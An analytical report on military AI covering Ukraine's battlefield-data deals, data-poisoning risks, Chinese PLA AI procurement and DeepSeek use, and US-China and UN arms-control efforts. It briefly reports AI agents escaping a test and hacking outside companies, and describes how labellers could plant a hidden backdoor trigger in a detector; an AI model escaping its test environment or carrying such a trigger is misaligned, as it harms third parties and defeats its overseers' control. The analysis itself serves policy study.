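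Enabled Intelligence, like the ministry, supplies Ukrainian footage. In June 2026 the company added a collection to its library that draws on more than half a million hours of drone video from the war, according to DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026). The labels cover objects in the air, types of vehicle and activity on the ground. Approved users in Ukraine, the United States and other NATO countries can buy the collection. Half a million hours contains about 54 billion frames, too many for people to label by hand, so the company probably labelled a sample or used software to produce most of the labels.

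Peter Kant, the chief executive, didn't tell DefenseScoop where the footage came from or which defence agencies were customers, so it is unclear whether the Ukrainian government approved the sale or earns anything from it. Steckler and Winter-Levy's argument depends on Ukraine having a single point of control over its data, and that control is weaker if an American company can sell a large archive of similar footage.

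### What Ukraine gets in return

Ukrainian companies use Avengers Labs for free. Foreign users may have to pay, depending on their agreement, but no prices are public. *How Ukraine is transforming its battlefield data* (Macaulay, 2026) found it unclear how Ukraine would charge. Fedorov said the main benefit would be faster development of AI that Ukraine could use against Russia. Hunder adds that Ukraine wants to keep its allies' interest and funding in the fifth year of the war.

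Britain's commitments in return are fairly vague. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* promises support from British universities, researchers and technology companies. The two countries will also explore low-power AI chips for drones, which could be very useful to Ukraine. But the agreement itself, the UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent*, states that it creates no legally binding obligations.

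Some Ukrainians doubt the exchange is fair. Valerii Markus, a serviceman and former chief sergeant, asked on Facebook what Ukraine receives for its combat data, according to EconoTimes. What it receives will vary by project. If a British company trains an interceptor on Ukrainian footage and supplies it to Ukraine, Ukraine clearly benefits. The partnership's first British product, however, will use buried fibre-optic cables as sensors to guard British bases.

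Steckler and Winter-Levy accept that Ukraine can't credibly threaten to cut off partners it relies on for weapons, but they think it can still make itself too useful to abandon. This is plausible for companies that need a steady supply of new images, but less so for the American government, whose support for Ukraine has depended much more on who is president.

### Does data give a lasting advantage?

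Battlefield data gets old quickly. If, for example, 5% of the vehicles a detector can still recognise became unrecognisable to it each month, about 46% would be unrecognisable after a year. Ukraine can keep up because its crews film the changes as they happen. Deborah Fairlamb, who invests in Ukrainian defence companies, told Euromaidan Press that this constant updating is Ukraine's real advantage. Foreign partners get the same footage later because of the security delay. If the war ends, the new footage will stop, and the archive will start to lose value for everyone.

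The data also transfers badly to some other wars. Steckler and Winter-Levy write that American and Israeli combat data can't replace Ukraine's, because most of it comes from overhead surveillance and fights against weaker opponents. By the same reasoning, Ukraine's footage of fields and tree lines would be a poor guide to a naval war in the Pacific. The data should transfer much better to wars that involve the same weapons. A Shahed drone looks the same over the Persian Gulf as over Kyiv, apart from the background, and four Middle Eastern countries asked for Ukraine's anti-drone specialists during the Iran war.

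The United States could also collect more data of its own. Its warships produce about 150 terabytes of sensor data a day, compared with the 5 terabytes of footage that Ritters says Ukraine adds. A Navy technology officer quoted by Steckler and Winter-Levy says the Navy captures only "minuscule percentages" of it. That data would be more useful than Ukrainian video for a war at sea, though most of it comes from peacetime.

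Simulation is another alternative. A program that draws a tank already has its exact position, so it can label the image accurately without human work, and engineers can produce rare situations whenever they like. But simulated battlefields are too clean, and a detector can come to rely on details that real cameras never record, then fail on real video. Engineers therefore often train on simulated images and use real ones to correct and test the result. As simulators improve, an army may need less battlefield footage, but it will still need some to check the simulator's accuracy.

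Russia has fought in the same war and has its own recordings, so Ukraine's lead over it depends on organisation. Analysts told Euromaidan Press that Russia has nothing like DELTA yet, and that its patchwork of systems mostly serves senior commanders. Russia also relied heavily on Western servers and lacks the storage to keep all its drone footage. It could fix these handicaps with money and Chinese help much faster than a country at peace could acquire combat experience.

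Selling military data to several states spreads the benefit among them. Ukraine's agreements are non-exclusive, and Enabled Intelligence sells to approved users across NATO, so no ally gains much of a lead over another. They may all gain an advantage over countries that can't buy the data. But a rival that captures or copies a drone developed with the data gets some of the benefit without seeing the data itself.

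Good data doesn't guarantee a good weapon. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that AI in Ukraine improves particular functions, such as recognising and tracking targets, but usually doesn't run a whole mission. Ukraine's data probably gives it and its partners a useful lead in drones and in defences against them, as long as the war supplies new footage. Having that data is much weaker evidence that they would have an advantage in other kinds of war.

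### Tampering

An enemy that knows its vehicles are being filmed for training can try to corrupt the data with decoys. If labellers mistake inflatable tanks for real ones, the detector will learn to find inflatable tanks. A dishonest labeller could cause more targeted errors. In 2017 researchers at New York University trained a street-sign detector that classified stop signs as speed-limit signs when a small sticker was present, and otherwise worked normally. A labeller could create a similar flaw by mislabelling vehicles that have a certain mark painted on the roof. Ordinary tests wouldn't reveal the flaw, because no vehicle in the test footage would carry the mark.

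Buyers can reduce the risk by having separate teams label the same images and by testing on footage that the supplier has never handled, though both cost money. NGA awarded Sequoia to a single company partly so that many programmes could share its labels. A hidden error in those labels could therefore affect many programmes.

### Data that exposes people

Combat footage shows people who never agreed to appear in a training set, including soldiers as they die and civilians near their homes. Removing names and coordinates protects them only partly. Data from a war can also be used in peacetime policing. The British government says its fibre-optic sensors will protect bases from "protestors" as well as hostile actors, and that airports, prisons and railways could use them later.

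Commercial data can expose military bases and personnel. In January 2018 a student noticed that a public map of exercise routes from the fitness app Strava showed the outlines of military bases in Syria and Afghanistan, because soldiers had worn trackers while jogging. In 2023 researchers at Duke University bought personal details of American service members from data brokers for as little as 12 cents each. Some brokers did little to check who was buying. Since April 2025 an American rule has banned the sale of large amounts of sensitive personal data, including locations, to China, Russia and several other countries, but a foreign buyer could still try to use a front company.

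Satellite images raise the same problem on a larger scale. In 2024 The Atlantic reported that Ukrainian officers had noticed customers ordering commercial images of sites in Ukraine shortly before Russian missiles hit them. This didn't prove that Russia was the buyer, since journalists and Ukraine's allies order images of many of the same places. A government can also cut off the supply. In March 2025, during a quarrel between Trump and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, the United States suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images on an American government system.

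## Private AI firms and the Chinese military

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and faced consequences for it. Many people in Washington assume that no Chinese company could refuse the Chinese military, and some treat every Chinese AI company as an arm of the state. That can mean the state owns the companies, could compel them to help, or already has them working for the military. A company might fit one of these descriptions but not the others.

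### Military-civil fusion

In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged China's state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods as well, partly to help the economy. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping has since made it central to defence policy. Military-civil fusion is meant to bring civilian technology into the Chinese military (the PLA) and expose the state-owned arms makers to outside competition. The government has made it easier for civilian companies to bid for military contracts, set up special zones for firms that do both civilian and military work, and given promising small companies titles such as "Little Giant", which bring state support.

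The reforms have had mixed success, and officials now use the phrase "military-civil fusion" less often in public, though their aims seem not to have changed. The policy is some evidence that not every company is an arm of the state, because a government that could order its AI companies to equip the army would have less need to attract them with contracts and subsidies.

### Who wins the contracts

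The best public evidence on the PLA's suppliers comes from CSET, which also published Probasco and colleagues' study of the PLA's requests. For *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 AI-related award notices that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. At least 3,789 organisations bid and 1,560 won at least one award. McFaul and colleagues sorted the 338 that had won at least twice into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", which are companies that don't report being state-owned. Two-thirds of these vendors were founded after 2010.

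| Type of supplier | Organisations | Contracts | Total of published prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 (12%) | About 410 (26%) | $242.9 million (63%) |
| Research institutions | 55 (16%) | 423 (26%) | $43.4 million (11%) |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 (72%) | 764 (48%) | $100.8 million (26%) |

(The 410 is an estimate from the state-owned enterprises' average price and the share of their contracts with no published price.)

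Although newer vendors predominate by number of companies, state-owned enterprises lead in contract value. The average state-owned enterprise's contract was worth about $747,000, more than four times the average for newer vendors. Eleven of the top fifteen winners were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defence ties. The China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, which makes radars and military electronics, won 90 contracts, the most of any state-owned enterprise.

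In *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push*, Sun (2026) cites the CSET figures as evidence that private firms are "doing most of the delivering". These firms are the largest group of suppliers and won the most contracts, but the published prices are evidence against this claim.

The research institutions include civilian universities. Tsinghua University, whose researchers founded Z.ai, won seven contracts, one of them for software that generates virtual targets for drones. East China Normal University, which an Australian think tank had rated a low security risk, won five.

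### What the notices leave out

The PLA doesn't publish its secret contracts, which probably include much of its most advanced work. State-owned enterprises have traditionally received the big weapons contracts without competition, so public notices may make newcomers look more important than they are. But McFaul and colleagues point out that a company that does well on a public contract may later be invited to bid for unadvertised work.

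The 2,090 notices CSET found that list a price are worth $535.5 million in total. That is less than half the ceiling on the Pentagon's contract with Palantir for the Maven Smart System. About 43% of the contracts went to organisations that won only once, and McFaul and colleagues didn't classify those. "AI-related" covers drones, data collection and any hardware that might run AI, so some of these contracts may involve very little machine learning.

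The notices are limited evidence of how fast Chinese military AI is growing. From May to December 2024, the PLA published 1,249 awards, 20% more than in the same months of 2023, and their total value rose by 12.5%. That rise in value would be just above Wallace's 10% threshold for an arms race. But these contracts amount to less than 0.1% of China's annual military spending, and the secret ones could be growing much faster or not at all.

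The classification depends on what companies write about themselves. McFaul and colleagues accept that many of the newer vendors almost certainly have informal or hidden ties to the state. The most successful newer vendor, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts, including one for translating speech and one for a decision-support system. The speech-recognition company iFlytek owned it until 2021, and iFlytek executives were among its owners after the sale. The United States restricted exports to iFlytek in 2019 over its role in surveillance.

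### Two suppliers

Sichuan Tengden, founded in 2016, makes the TB-001, a medium-sized armed drone that the PLA Rocket Force has flown around Japan and Taiwan. Tengden is one of the first companies outside the state sector known to have sold the PLA a complete weapon system. Although it counts as a nontraditional vendor, it had close ties to the state from early on. Its founder had helped design fighter jets at a state-owned aircraft institute, and two provincial-level governments have invested heavily in the company.

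Shanxi 100 Trust Information Technology looks more like an ordinary private business. It has 266 employees and is based in a coal-mining province. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found that private companies had won most of the PLA's contracts for tools built on models from DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, and that 100 Trust had one of the largest. It may work on classified projects. Its computers run mainly on Huawei chips, so American export controls are less of a problem for its customers. Its known defence orders are for AI hardware and are worth tens of millions of renminbi (10 million is about $1.4 million).

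In February 2026 the PLA banned 100 Trust from all military contracts for a year because it had submitted false documents in a bid. Sun argues that private firms win this work because they can adapt a free model quickly, and that the same speed tempts them to exaggerate what they can do. That is plausible, but Sun doesn't say what was false in the documents, and state-owned firms cheat too. The ban is better evidence that the company's relationship with the state is much like any contractor's with a customer, since 100 Trust had to compete for its contracts and the PLA punished it for cheating.

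### How DeepSeek's models reach the army

DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models. An integrator that wants to sell one to the PLA can download the files, which for R1 take up roughly 700 gigabytes, and copy them to servers on a closed military network. Its engineers then connect the model to the army's maps and reports, perhaps train it further on military examples, and write the software that officers will use. The integrator doesn't need permission or help from DeepSeek, which earns nothing from the sale and may never find out about it.

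DeepSeek's licence for the original version of its V3 model, released in December 2024, prohibited military use. A month later, the company released R1 under a standard licence without that restriction. Keeping the restriction might not have made much difference, since researchers linked to the PLA adapted Llama despite Meta's ban on military use. Few people took that as evidence that Meta was working for China, and DeepSeek should be judged by the same standard. A mention of DeepSeek in a military document doesn't prove a partnership.

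There is plenty of evidence that the PLA wants to use Chinese firms' AI models. Reuters (2025) found a dozen PLA tenders that indicated the use of DeepSeek and one that mentioned Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. In March 2025 a military unit in Anhui Province asked for a cyber training system that would work with "DeepSeek and other large models" and include "intelligent attack", according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. The state-owned arms maker Norinco has shown the P60, a vehicle that uses DeepSeek and can drive itself at 50 kilometres per hour while supporting combat units.

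It is much less clear how well any of this works. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners. Reuters couldn't verify this, and the comparison measures only speed, not the quality of the assessments.

Cheung and Lau describe complaints from some Chinese military researchers about unsteady response times, tests on small samples and overly aggressive assignment of targets. Experts at one PLA academy reportedly considered R1 too large for small drones and preferred the "more compact" V3. But DeepSeek built R1 from V3 and the two are the same size, so either the experts or the summary of their work is wrong.

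### What the United States alleges

In June 2025 a senior American official, speaking anonymously, went further and said that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. According to The Deep Dive, the official said DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the PLA and related organisations. Those mentions could all come from integrators using DeepSeek's free weights. The official also accused DeepSeek of providing technology services, which would be real evidence of cooperation, but the US government has not published proof. DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions about military use of its models.

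The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply. In 2025 a committee of officials from several departments approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Trump administration still hadn't added them by June 2026 because it wanted to avoid friction with Beijing. A company's absence from the list therefore doesn't show that officials think it is harmless.

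The Pentagon keeps a list of "Chinese military companies". It can't buy from them directly and, from 2027, can't buy their products through other suppliers either. The list grew from 134 entities to 188 in June 2026, according to *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms* (Liu, 2026). The additions included Alibaba and Baidu, but not DeepSeek. The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) gives a brief reason for each listing. Many mention the industry ministry, which oversees China's technology sector, or the state-assets commission, which supervises state-owned companies.

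| Company | Main business | Pentagon's published reason |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Baidu, SenseTime | Online services and AI | "Affiliated" with the industry ministry and, indirectly, the state-assets commission |
| Tencent | Online services and AI | Indirectly "affiliated" with the PLA |
| Unitree | Robots | Partly state-owned through intermediaries; a "Little Giant" |
| JOUAV | Drones | "Affiliated" with the PLA and the industry ministry; a "Little Giant"; based in a fusion zone |

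These reasons vary widely in strength. CSET separately found that JOUAV had won 12 PLA contracts, mostly for drones and related equipment. Chinese state media have shown armed Unitree robot dogs in military drills, although an army could buy them through a dealer. An unexplained affiliation with the industry ministry is much weaker evidence, because a large technology company can hardly avoid dealing with that ministry. The Pentagon may have better evidence that it keeps secret.

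Alibaba sued in June, arguing that the Pentagon had given no substantial evidence and had violated the company's rights to due process and free speech, according to *Alibaba sues Pentagon over China military blacklist* (Dang, 2026), which appeared in a newspaper that Alibaba owns. The company says it builds its products for retail, logistics and business customers, and denies any military ties. In October a judge stopped the government from denying contracts to companies because they do business with Alibaba's lobbyists, but Alibaba remains on the Pentagon's list while its main case continues.

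Other companies have had more success against the designation itself. Baptista and Chen (2026) report in *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist* that in August an appeals court saw merit in an argument by the drone maker DJI and told a lower court to reconsider. DJI had argued that the unclassified records didn't show that it contributed to China's defence industry. The same month, another court blocked the listing of the biotechnology company WuXi AppTec.

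Beijing called the listings groundless and responded with its own. On 22 June it banned exports of dual-use goods to 10 American companies, including the drone makers Red Cat and Teal, and barred 46 from Chinese government contracts, according to *China adds 10 US firms to export control list* (Tao and Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The export ban could matter more than the contract ban, because American drone makers have often relied on Chinese parts.

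### Comparison with American suppliers

In both countries the government sets broad aims, the military advertises for what it wants, and companies compete to supply it. China's government does more to shape the industry beforehand, through investment, titles and military-civil fusion zones. But Defense One's *The big threat left out of Xi's parade* (2025) cites British research that found Chinese AI companies have more freedom than other Chinese firms over products, funding and hiring. Most of the newer vendors aren't under American sanctions, and Defense One concludes from this that China is trying to "trick consumers" abroad into funding its military. The lack of sanctions doesn't show that, because Washington decides whom to sanction and many of these firms are too small for it to have noticed.

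The largest American AI developers work directly with the Pentagon. Public Chinese records mostly show integrators using other companies' models, though Chinese developers may have secret military contracts.

A Chinese company can avoid most military work by not bidding, and most companies probably do. Refusing a direct request would be much harder. A 2017 law requires organisations to support state intelligence work, and companies have seen what can happen to those that defy the government. In 2020 regulators halted a huge share sale by Ant Group, an Alibaba affiliate, less than two weeks after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in public. Anthropic's refusal also harmed the company, but it could announce its decision, sue the government and win in one of two courts. No Chinese AI company is known to have had a similar public dispute with the PLA. None may have objected, or those that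 did may have kept quiet.

Chinese award notices name the winner and often the losing bidders, and about three-quarters give the price. By contrast, The Intercept had to sue to get even redacted versions of the Pentagon's AI contracts. But American budgets, congressional hearings and court cases reveal far more about how the system works. China's government has already restricted foreigners' access to company registers and court records, and Sun warns that it could restrict the military notices next. The requests for bids that CSET studied have already gone offline.

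State-owned enterprises still received 63% of the money whose destination is known in CSET's sample. Nobody has published a matching count for American military AI. Long-established companies such as Lockheed Martin still build most of America's major weapons, but newer firms such as Palantir and OpenAI lead in putting general-purpose AI on military networks. Older defence firms therefore seem to have kept a stronger position in China than in America, at least in the contracts the PLA chooses to publish.

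## Agreements to limit the competition

American and Chinese suppliers of military AI answer to different governments, so limiting both armies would require an agreement between those governments. The agreement could limit capability, meaning what armies or companies may build or own, or use, meaning what armies may do with what they have. Or it could just build confidence by giving each side information about the other or a number to call in a crisis.

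| Kind of agreement | Example | What someone has to verify | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on capability | No training run above a set size | How many advanced chips each side has, and what they compute | Satellite photographs, electricity use, chip sales records, inspections |
| Limit on use | A human approves every strike | Whether a person really made the decision | Tamper-proof records, investigations afterwards |
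| Confidence-building measure | A hotline for AI incidents | Whether someone answers, and warns in time | Test calls, regular meetings |

Limits on capability need the most intrusive checks. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way for inspectors to enforce a cap on training, though no rival states have tried it. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights it was working on. Inspectors would pick chips at random, and the owner would have to identify the training run that produced each fingerprint and prove it by repeating part of that run. If 1% of the chips had worked on a forbidden run, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But inspectors can only sample chips they know about, so they would also have to track chips from the factory onwards.

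A limit on use is hard to verify because a drone looks the same whether or not a person approved its target. The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested a partial solution in 2013. An army would record every attack, including the operator's order, and give an international body a short code computed from the record. The code would reveal nothing about the attack, but changing the record later would produce a different code. After a disputed strike, investigators could ask for the record and check it against the code.

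This would show that nobody had edited the record, but not that the officer had thought about the decision. American forces hit about 340 targets a day in the Iran campaign. One officer approving that many in an eight-hour shift would have about 85 seconds for each.

Confidence-building measures need little verification, but they can still fail. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies on avoiding incidents at sea worked better. It had no inspections, but officers from both navies met every year to review complaints.

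### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026, and the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the talks planned for that autumn as the first on AI since Trump's return to office.

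Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own list of results. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) includes a regular dialogue about AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. It adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), describes the dialogue and the channel in nearly the same words and at no greater length. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, called the Chinese statement light on details.

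The main difference is that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where China wrote "AI". Trump wants American officials to use the new term for all AI, but many researchers use "superintelligence" only for AI far beyond human ability, which doesn't exist yet. An official who didn't want to report a fault in an ordinary targeting program could therefore argue that the fault was not a "super intelligence" incident.

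On 10 November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release and to warn each other directly about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

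It is also unclear which incidents count as serious. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked outside companies. The US government might have kept this from China because the known victims were American, or shared it because the next victims might be in other countries. A government also has some reason to delay a warning, because a rival could learn from it what a model can do.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. Lawder and Chiacu quote three versions of this from the same interview, and they would permit quite different things:

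| Bessent's wording | A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles by itself | A swarm that picks its own targets in a big attack ordered by a general |
|---|---|---|
| Humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" | Forbidden, unless switching it on counts as involvement | Forbidden, unless the general's order counts |
| AI should not "be autonomous for major military actions" | Probably allowed | Probably forbidden |
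| "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | Allowed | Allowed |

The last version would change very little, because it covers only the decision to start an operation, and no government is known to want a machine to make that decision. The hard questions are about how staff identify targets and how weapons engage them.

China's account is even vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for the two countries to communicate more about AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The report doesn't describe this as an agreement between the two leaders. Xi's call doesn't mention military decisions, and the report doesn't mention the incident channel or the military memorandum. The report doesn't contradict Bessent, and China may well accept his version, but Xinhua reports no Chinese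 promise to follow it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted nine days after the meeting that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

Neither government agreed to limit what it builds. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. The 2026 agreements therefore consist of confidence-building measures and one limit on use, which has no agreed text.

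### Talks among many states

The main UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons its members consider especially cruel or indiscriminate. In 1995 its members banned lasers designed to blind people, before any army had deployed them widely. They have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. The CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

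Its members held a five-day review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. By the midpoint, 98 states supported a legally binding agreement, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Russia then refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final document, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). On 21 November the states instead decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling what it would contain or whether it would be binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also holds Russia and the United States responsible for the outcome.

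States that support a treaty may want very different treaties. In a 2018 paper for the CCW, China listed five features of the autonomous weapons it had in mind, including that nobody could stop them once started and that they could learn and expand their abilities on their own. A drone with an off switch would not fit that description, so China could support a ban on such weapons and still build nearly any autonomous weapon.

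A separate series of summits deals with responsible military AI in general, including decision-support systems. At the summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a declaration of 20 non-binding principles. The signatories included Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine. The United States and China attended but declined to sign, and Russia didn't sign either. The United States had endorsed the statements from both earlier summits, in 2023 and 2024, while China had endorsed only the first.

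The 98 states could write a treaty without the others, as supporters of bans on landmines and cluster bombs did in 1997 and 2008. The United States, Russia and China never joined either treaty. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the landmine treaty because they fear Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise lose the states with the most dangerous neighbours.

Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, told an audience in Beijing that a global convention was unrealistic for now. *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall* (Yang, 2026) reports that Geiss saw broad agreement on three principles: the laws of war apply to AI weapons, humans must control the use of force, and AI should stay out of nuclear command. He also suggested that the United States and China pause before crossing technical thresholds that scientists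 would define. Zhou Bo, a retired Chinese senior colonel, said at the same event that the two countries should lead in making the rules. Geiss's pause would limit capability, so it would need far more checking than the principles.

### Can arms control work for AI?

Sceptics usually rely on four claims:

1. Governments can easily hide software.
2. Military AI and civilian AI are often the same thing, so a ban on one would hit the other.
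3. People can copy software quickly, so limits won't hold.
4. Private companies make it, so governments can't promise to stop it.

They conclude that no agreement could hold back military AI.

Training a frontier model is much harder to hide than training a small one. A data centre with 100,000 advanced chips needs roughly 150 megawatts, more power than 100,000 American homes use, and its cooling equipment and power lines are visible in satellite images. Only a few factories make such chips. But a few dozen chips could train a vehicle detector for drone video, and satellite images would not reveal the work. A finished model is also much easier to hide than its training, because even one as large as DeepSeek's R1 can run on a single server with eight advanced chips.

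A cap on training would also need regular updates. If the computing needed to get the same result fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 3,700 in three years, and inspectors would have far more buildings to check.

Dual use is a more serious obstacle. In 2023, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compared past weapons technologies and found arms control hardest when military and civilian versions look alike and both are common throughout the economy. Inspectors then have to look almost everywhere, and the inspected state worries about revealing its other secrets. AI fits this description very well, though Vaynman and Volpe also argue that an AI arms race could motivate governance.

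Still, states have made treaties on dual-use technology before, with mixed results:

| Treaty | What it bans | Inspections | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | Using chemical and biological weapons in war | None | Britain and Germany held back on the battlefield in the Second World War; Japan used gas in China |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Making or keeping biological weapons | None | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme |
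| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Making, keeping or using chemical weapons | Yes, including at civilian factories | Members had destroyed all declared stocks by 2023; Syria joined and still used chemical weapons |
| CCW protocol on blinding lasers, 1995 | Using or transferring them | None | No widespread use |

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the most useful comparison. Manufacturers use thiodiglycol to make ink, but an army can use it to make mustard gas. The treaty therefore bans toxic chemicals and their ingredients according to purpose, and inspectors check whether a factory's stocks fit its civilian business. A similar rule for AI could allow a vision model but restrict connecting it to a weapon that fires without human approval. Inspectors can weigh and test chemicals, but a connection between two programs is much harder to find, and an army could add it after the inspectors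 had left.

Rapid copying defeats most limits on owning a model, but not limits on using one. Britain and Germany both had large stocks of poison gas in the Second World War and could have made more. Neither used it on the battlefield, largely because each expected the other to retaliate. Japan used gas against Chinese forces, which couldn't retaliate in kind. This suggests that a limit on use can survive without inspections if each side would suffer for breaking it. But gas was also awkward to use and less useful than many generals had hoped. An army that found autonomous weapons decisive would be much more tempted to break a limit on their use.

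The sceptics' case is therefore strong against a ban on owning small military models, but considerably weaker against limits on the largest training runs and rules for especially dangerous uses, such as nuclear command. It hardly applies to hotlines, which don't require anyone to find hidden software.

### Signals of restraint

A government can also limit its own weapons without an agreement and invite its rival to do the same. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from service abroad and at sea. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar Soviet steps eight days later. These steps needed no treaty, and neither side inspected the other. But a rival may not reciprocate. After Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme.

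A signal is convincing if a government that planned to cheat would lose more by sending it than it would gain from being trusted. Suppose being trusted is worth 10 to each government. A peaceful government would lose 5 in secrets by letting foreign observers watch tests of a drone's approval controls, but a government that secretly plans to remove those controls would lose 20. Only the peaceful government would issue the invitation, so its rival would learn something about its intentions. The rival would learn very little from a press release about human control, because both kinds of government would lose almost nothing by issuing one.

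Bessent's interview is closer to the press release. It made things slightly harder for American officers who want autonomous weapons, because they now have to explain how their plans fit his words. But in a January memo that Chinese planners can also read, Hegseth told the same officers that moving too slowly was the greater danger.

### What private supply changes

Governments can, in principle, make promises for private companies, because treaties bind states, and states then pass laws that bind companies. Private firms made most of the chemicals covered by the Chemical Weapons Convention, and much of the industry supported the treaty.

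Delay in applying a treaty to private companies would be a major problem for an agreement on AI. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress didn't pass the law applying it to American companies until October 1998. AI companies can release several generations of models in 18 months. American companies also submit new models for government review voluntarily, so the US government would need stronger legal powers before it could promise China that none of them would cross an agreed threshold. China's government could probably impose a limit on its companies faster, but foreigners would find it harder to tell whether those companies had obeyed.

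Private supply can also delay warnings sent through an incident channel between rival states. If a company's model escapes from a test, the company will usually know first. It has to tell its government, which must then decide whether to tell the rival. Even if both governments act in good faith, the warning may arrive late because the company may spend days finding out what happened or deciding whether it has to report the escape.

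Open-weight models pose a different problem. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. If China had agreed the next day to a limit that the model exceeded, it could have ordered Moonshot to delete its own copy, but the copies others had downloaded would have remained. A capability limit therefore has to apply before publication, and it has to cover open-weight developers as well as closed ones. If the United States and China froze closed models but let open ones improve, the open models might catch up in about three months, which is the current lag. A limit on use would still apply to a published model, because it binds the army that runs the model, wherever the model came from.

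Private supply also has some advantages for arms control. Few companies can train frontier models, and they depend on even fewer chip makers. A regulator could inspect all these firms, but not every army unit that runs a copy of a model.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, four days after Xi left Washington, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", with outsiders and independent boards doing some of the checking. Trump called it "morally binding", which suggests that no court could enforce it. The accord mentions possible future laws but doesn't commit anyone to them.

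| Question | The accord |
|---|---|
| Who checks the companies? | Their own controls, their boards and outside evaluators |
| What happens if one breaks it? | Basu reports no penalty |
| Does it limit the speed of development? | No |
| Does it limit military use? | Basu reports no such limit |
| Does it cover the other large American suppliers? | Amazon, Microsoft and Palantir are not among the signatories |
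| Does it cover Chinese companies? | No |

Vice President JD Vance presented the administration's approach as working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the industry accord too, but called it only "a start".

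If outside evaluators get real access to unreleased models, they might catch a dangerous flaw before an army starts using the model, and a future treaty could build on their methods. But the accord gives China little reason to slow down. Chinese officials would learn of the evaluators' findings only if the companies or Washington shared them, and the companies would be reluctant to reveal weaknesses to a rival.

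OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had already agreed to do classified work for the Pentagon, and nothing in Basu's account suggests that the accord changes those agreements. The companies can also abandon the accord more easily than a state can leave a treaty, which usually requires formal notice. In 2025, less than seven years after pledging not to build weapons, Google dropped the pledge, and nobody outside the company had the power to stop it.
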